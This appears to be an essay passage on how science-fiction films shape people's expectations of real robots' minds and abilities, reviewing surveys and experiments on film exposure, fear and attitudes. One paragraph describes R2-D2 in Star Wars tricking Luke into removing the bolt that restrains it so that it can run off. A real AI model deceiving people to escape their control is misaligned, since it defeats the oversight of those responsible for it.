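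Spielberg shows David's love being switched on by a list of words but doesn't explain how words could produce it. David also lacks the bodily needs that Man and Damasio think feeling starts from. He doesn't eat, and when he copies the family at dinner, technicians have to clean spinach out of his machinery. His companion Teddy, a robot bear, walks, talks and gives sensible advice. Teddy also keeps a lock of Monica's hair and produces it much later, when David needs it. The other characters see Teddy as just an old toy, and none of them wonders how he came to remember such things and care about a child.

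R2-D2, the small dome-headed robot in *Star Wars* (1977), is like a clever, stubborn pet. It understands speech but answers in beeps and whistles, so viewers have to guess its feelings from its tone and another robot's translations. R2-D2 shows Luke, a farm boy, part of a recorded message and suggests that he might see the rest if he removed the bolt that stops the robot from running away. Luke takes off the bolt, the message disappears, and R2-D2 leaves that night to deliver it. This trick requires a goal of its own and the ability to predict what Luke will believe, which is close to the ability that false-belief tests measure in children. Nobody in the film explains why a robot that repairs spaceships would have that goal or that ability.

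In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company sells digital creatures called "digients" as pets for a virtual world. They can also use robot bodies to visit the physical one. Ana, a former zookeeper, raises a digient called Jax over many years. In the story, there is no quick way to get a mind like Jax's, because its knowledge comes from years of living with someone who looks after it. Turing expected much the same of his child machine. Chiang explains how Jax learns, but he takes for granted that digients can become fond of people and get upset.

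Writers don't have to justify any of this, since audiences accept it as part of the plot. The same assumptions could mislead people about a real robot.

### How films portray robots

Robots in films usually interact well with people. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) examined 108 robots from 134 popular science-fiction films. Of the 74 with a humanlike body, 68 could interact with people almost as well as another person could. Most real robots belonged to the lowest of the study's four levels of intelligence, which involves moving quickly and accurately under someone's control. Film-makers showed little interest in such robots, perhaps because it is hard to build a story around them.

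Robots in films are also commonly loyal. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 were clearly loyal to their owners. Film audiences have been watching faithful robots for decades, though Brooks does not expect a real robot to even seem as faithful as a dog before 2048.

The films rarely dealt with practical problems such as limited memory, though in *Next Gen* (2018) a robot has to erase some of its memories because it is running out of space. Saffari and colleagues also noticed that film robots with memories tend to have humanlike emotions, and that a robot can lose its personality when it loses its memory, as happens in *Wall-E*. A robot dog can recognise its owner's face without caring about her, but a viewer of these films might conclude that a robot that remembers its owner must care about her.

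*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) analysed 34 popular films and franchises and found that fictional robots are far more capable than the best-known robots on sale. It also found that film robots typically either have extreme social abilities or are violent and destructive, with the sociable kind slightly more common. Their relationships with people therefore tend to be friendly or antagonistic. Robot dogs on screen can be either kind. In *A.X.L.* (2018), a military robot dog befriends a teenager, while the robot dogs in a 2017 episode of *Black Mirror* hunt people down. Aibo doesn't closely resemble either, since it is friendly but can't rescue people and spends a good deal of time charging.

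These analyses describe films and don't measure what audiences expect. Saffari and colleagues predict that the public has come to expect fully humanlike interaction from future robots, but they say questionnaires would be needed to check this. Nearly all the films they studied were in English, and they left out Japanese animation, which has its own tradition of robot characters.

In *Fictional robots as a data source in HRI research* (HRI is human–robot interaction), Kriz, Ferro and colleagues (2010) compared robots in science-fiction films with people's expectations of real robots. According to Horstmann and Krämer's summary, the study found that the films reliably gave robots humanlike cognitive abilities, and that this was positively correlated with the cognitive abilities respondents expected of real robots. The correlation doesn't prove that respondents got their expectations from films.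 People may expect a robot to remember and calculate because computers do, and screenwriters may have started from the same idea.

### What people expect robots to feel

Horstmann and Krämer also interviewed 13 students aged 20 to 31 about future social robots. They asked separately what the students expected and what they would like, because earlier studies had often mixed the two.

| What students said about social robots | Number out of 13 |
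|---|---|
| They will imitate human emotions | 8 |
| They will recognise people's emotions and react to them | 7 |
| They will have emotions of their own | 3 |
| They will not have emotions of their own | 10 |
| They will have a will and consciousness of their own | 3 |
| They will not have a will or consciousness of their own | 12 |
| They will not be able to feel empathy | 8 |
| I would like them to have empathy and compassion | 6 |

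So most of the students distinguished showing an emotion from having one, much as philosophers do. At least two must have given both answers about will and consciousness, perhaps because they had different robots or different times in mind.

Nine of the 13 students brought up robot films, and seven mentioned a fear that robots would rise up against people. Twelve said that robots would have no will of their own, so at least six of the seven who mentioned an uprising must have said this too. People can evidently talk about a frightening story, and perhaps feel some of the fear, without believing its portrayal of robots' minds.

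The students' wishes mostly matched their expectations, except about empathy, which many wanted but few expected. They neither expected nor particularly wanted feelings that would matter only to the robot, such as sadness. A companion robot would suit them well if it seemed to care about its owner but, unlike a dog or a child, had no troubles of its own.

### Surveys of film exposure and fear

In their larger survey, Horstmann and Krämer examined what predicted two kinds of worry about robots. They measured whether participants expected a threat by their agreement with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans," and general anxiety by agreement with statements such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me." In the table, 0.28 means that the worry rises by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) when the predictor rises by one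 standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. Asterisks mark the two statistically significant results.

| Predictor | Expecting a threat | General anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing "bad" fictional robots, such as HAL 9000 | 0.28* | 0.08 |
| Knowing "good" fictional robots, such as R2-D2 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Seeing reports about real robots | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Contact with real robots | −0.09 | 0.03 |
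| Enthusiasm for technology | −0.09 | −0.32* |
| Confidence in using technology | 0.00 | −0.09 |

Each additional "bad" robot a person knew was associated with a score about 0.08 points higher on the five-point threat scale, so someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who knew none. This is a noticeable difference, but the six predictors together explained only 5.6 percent of the variation in expecting a threat and 17.1 percent in anxiety.

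In a separate analysis, experience with robots, which mostly meant knowing fictional ones and seeing reports about real ones, predicted higher ratings of robots' skills (0.36). Higher ratings in turn predicted a stronger expectation that robots would become part of daily life (0.60). People who were more enthusiastic about technology tended to rate robots' skills higher (0.20), while those more confident in using it tended to rate them lower (−0.17).

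The questions about skills included some about minds, such as whether robots can feel pain. On average, people rated robots' humanlike skills at 1.56 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for machine-like skills. But the analysis combined both kinds of skill into a single measure that reflected the machine-like skills about twice as strongly as the humanlike ones, so it doesn't show that people who know more film robots are more likely to think that real ones can suffer.

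All these results are correlations, which Horstmann and Krämer say can't establish causes. Someone who already worries about robots may remember the Terminator better. Participants also answered the questions about fictional robots before those about their expectations, so the survey may have reminded them of film villains.

Two other surveys linked films to more positive attitudes. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) surveyed 287 people, 132 of them at a London film event and the rest online. The more of 12 robot films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes to robots were (a correlation of −0.281, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation). When the films were considered one by one, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E* had a significant association with attitudes, and it was small. Riek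 and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction may have been interested in technology already. They did not ask participants whether robots have minds.

It is also hard to say which films portray robots negatively, because a bleak film can still make its audience feel sorry for the robot. Riek and colleagues put *A.I.* in the negative half of their list, but the ratings by Horstmann and Krämer's participants placed its robot, David, among the "good" robots, with R2-D2 and Wall-E.

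Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to name up to three films with a robot in them. People who recalled more robots were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled humanlike or sympathetic ones had more positive attitudes. Penn State's account of the study, *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, suggests that remembering film robots may help to ease anxiety. But this was a survey, and people who are comfortable with robots may remember more of them. Everyone in the published breakdown recalled at least one film, so the results offer little evidence about people who recall none. The survey asked about anxiety, usefulness, ease of use and willingness to adopt a robot, none of which requires a belief about its mind.

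Other surveys have linked science fiction to more fear, according to a Hungarian review by Pintér (2026), *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*. In 2015, Liang and Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 Americans. Those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences such as age.

Pintér concludes that the effects of science fiction on lay people depend strongly on context. For example, Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether Americans supported AI. Fans who followed technology news supported it more, while fans who often talked about technology with others supported it less. In another American survey, Young and Carpenter found that science-fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the researchers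 had first prompted them to think about science fiction.

This could explain why the surveys disagree, since they recruited different people and asked about different things. A fan who would happily own a robot dog may still oppose armed robots. Pintér found few experiments on how science fiction changes people's attitudes and no long-term studies that followed the same people, so it is too early to say which contexts matter most.

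### Film robots and beliefs about a real robot's mind

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, asked more directly about minds. In this survey, 410 American adults explained what a robot is, named up to nine robot characters from memory, and watched a video of Ray, the humanoid robot in Koban and Banks's later studies. They then rated Ray's mental capacities on seven-point scales. The average ratings were 5.02 for perceiving and interacting with the world, 3.06 for social and moral thinking, and 2.42 for feeling.

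The number of characters people recalled was not significantly related to how they judged Ray. If films persuaded people that robots have feelings, people who recalled more film robots might be expected to see more feeling in a real one. However, the published statistics imply that this analysis included only about 49 of the 410 people, too few to rule out a modest effect.

People's feelings about the characters did have a weak but significant relationship with how they judged Ray. Banks suggests that repeated sympathy for fictional robots may become a mental shortcut that people use when they meet a real one. A simpler possibility is that some people sympathise easily with everyone, including robots. The judgements covered trust and morality as well as mental capacities, so the result isn't specifically about minds.

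Films also had little apparent effect on how people described robots. Most participants mentioned the tasks robots perform and the fact that people program them. Whether they mentioned these things was not significantly related to how many characters they recalled or how much they sympathised with those characters.

### Experiments with stories

Experiments can show cause because researchers assign stories to participants at random. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed each of 56 students one of two full-length films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. The other 27 watched a film about a man who claims to have built a time machine.

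Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what service robots could do for elderly people. They scored about one point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. The film caused this change, but their clearer idea wasn't necessarily accurate, because students who could name more chores for a robot might have learned of chores that only Frank's robot can do.

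The film did not make students reliably more willing to use a service robot. Their average willingness was 0.16 points higher than the other group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appel and colleagues found an indirect link. Students with a clearer idea of such robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this way were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random, so the later links are correlations. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of the robots may have put some students off.

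Nobody asked these students whether a robot could care about its owner. *Robot & Frank* would have been a good film for that question, because Frank becomes attached to his robot even though it tells him that it is not alive. Viewers might have become more convinced that robots feel nothing, or they might have found the friendship more convincing than the robot's denial.

Appel and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Mara and Appel gave people either a short story about a robot or a leaflet with no story. People who read the story found the robot less eerie, and the difference was linked to how humanlike they thought it was. The story therefore affected how people saw the robot, but someone can find a robot humanlike without thinking it has a mind.

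Experiments on other topics suggest how fiction might affect beliefs about robot minds. Rapp and colleagues found that people used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, though less often than information from realistic ones. A viewer could similarly pick up the idea that robots remember everything, without deciding to believe it.

### Why robot dystopias are easier to imagine

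Fiction may also determine which future robots people can imagine, including ones they don't expect to exist. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with robots and AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they thought would happen.

The students described bad futures with machine dictatorships and wars against robots, and one answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. More than half said that the bad future was easier to talk about. Several explained that there are more stories about bad futures, because films need conflict and a world where everyone is happy has little of it.

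Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap", and it also affected the kind of robot that students imagined. Sentient machines appeared mainly in their bad futures, while their good futures contained smart homes and obedient helpers that wouldn't need to feel anything. Oliveira and Yadollahi found that friendly robots are slightly more common in films than destructive ones, so a lack of likeable film robots probably doesn't explain the gap. Films have plenty of appealing robots, but few are set in worlds where people would want to live. R2-D2, for example, is very likeable, but its story takes place during a war.

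The students mostly didn't believe the bad futures they had imagined. They thought science fiction exaggerated real problems and that its more extreme events were 100 to 200 years away. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so negative.

Fifty of the 60 interviewees mentioned science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." But mentioning a film doesn't show that it caused the belief. A student who already fears losing control of machines may bring up *The Matrix* because the interviewer will understand the reference.

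Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024 and 2025. Students in the second group relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience of AI. Some thought ChatGPT made the old stories more plausible, and others thought it showed how exaggerated they were. The two groups were made up of different people, so part of the change may reflect who took part. If the change is real, companion robots could have a similar effect once enough people have lived with one.

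### When a real robot falls short

A real robot may disappoint people who expect it to behave like one in a film. Shibata chose a seal for Paro, and Angle a bear-like creature for the Familiar, partly so that people wouldn't compare the robots with pets they know well. People can still compare them with film robots, which many have seen follow a conversation across a noisy room.

The disappointment may have more to do with skills than with feelings, since Horstmann and Krämer's participants expected a good deal of machine-like skill and very little humanlike ability. An owner who never expected her robot dog to love her may still be annoyed if it ignores its name. *Imagining human–robot encounters* analyses 158 stories that people made up about meeting a robot at a youth centre. In the happy stories, the robot followed ordinary social rules, and this was enough for the encounter to go smoothly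 despite the robot's technical limitations. In the unhappy ones, it was rude, unresponsive or socially inept, and people came to distrust it. Although these encounters were imagined, they suggest that people might accept a robot's limited abilities if it behaved politely.

Disappointment may also be temporary. Pintér describes a study in which Bruckenberger and colleagues interviewed people who met IURO, a real robot designed for city streets. Films had raised people's expectations of robots and given them some fears, but both adjusted to the real robot. In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, people who had more contact with robots expected slightly less threat from them, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Horstmann and Krämer recommend experiments on how people react when a robot they meet for the first time doesn't match their expectations.

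People may also expect too much because they infer general ability from one skill. Banks describes a theory that could explain this, in which a person's idea of a robot is a network of linked features and noticing one brings the others to mind. Someone who has seen many silver, humanlike robots commit violence in films may think of violence when they see a real silver robot, even if it does nothing threatening.

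The same process could apply to abilities. Suppose a robot dog recognises its owner at the door. A real dog that does this would probably also notice if she fell over, as would most robots in films. The owner may therefore assume that her robot would notice too, even if its software can match faces but not detect falls. One impressive video could lead to a similar mistake, which may partly explain why, as Brooks complains, many people think that dog-like robots already exist.

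Fischer found that people expect a robot to understand the kinds of sentence it produces. That fits this explanation, but producing and understanding sentences are closely related skills. Banks did not test whether people make the broader inference from one skill to a whole mind, or whether films encourage it. Researchers could show people a robot doing one thing well, such as recognising a face, and ask what else it can do. If they first showed a randomly chosen half of the participants a film about a capable robot, they could find out whether the film made the inference more likely.

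The inference could also lead people to underestimate a robot. Someone who sees a robot dog misunderstand a simple command may decide that it is stupid and stop trusting it near the stairs, even if the sensors that keep it from falling work perfectly.
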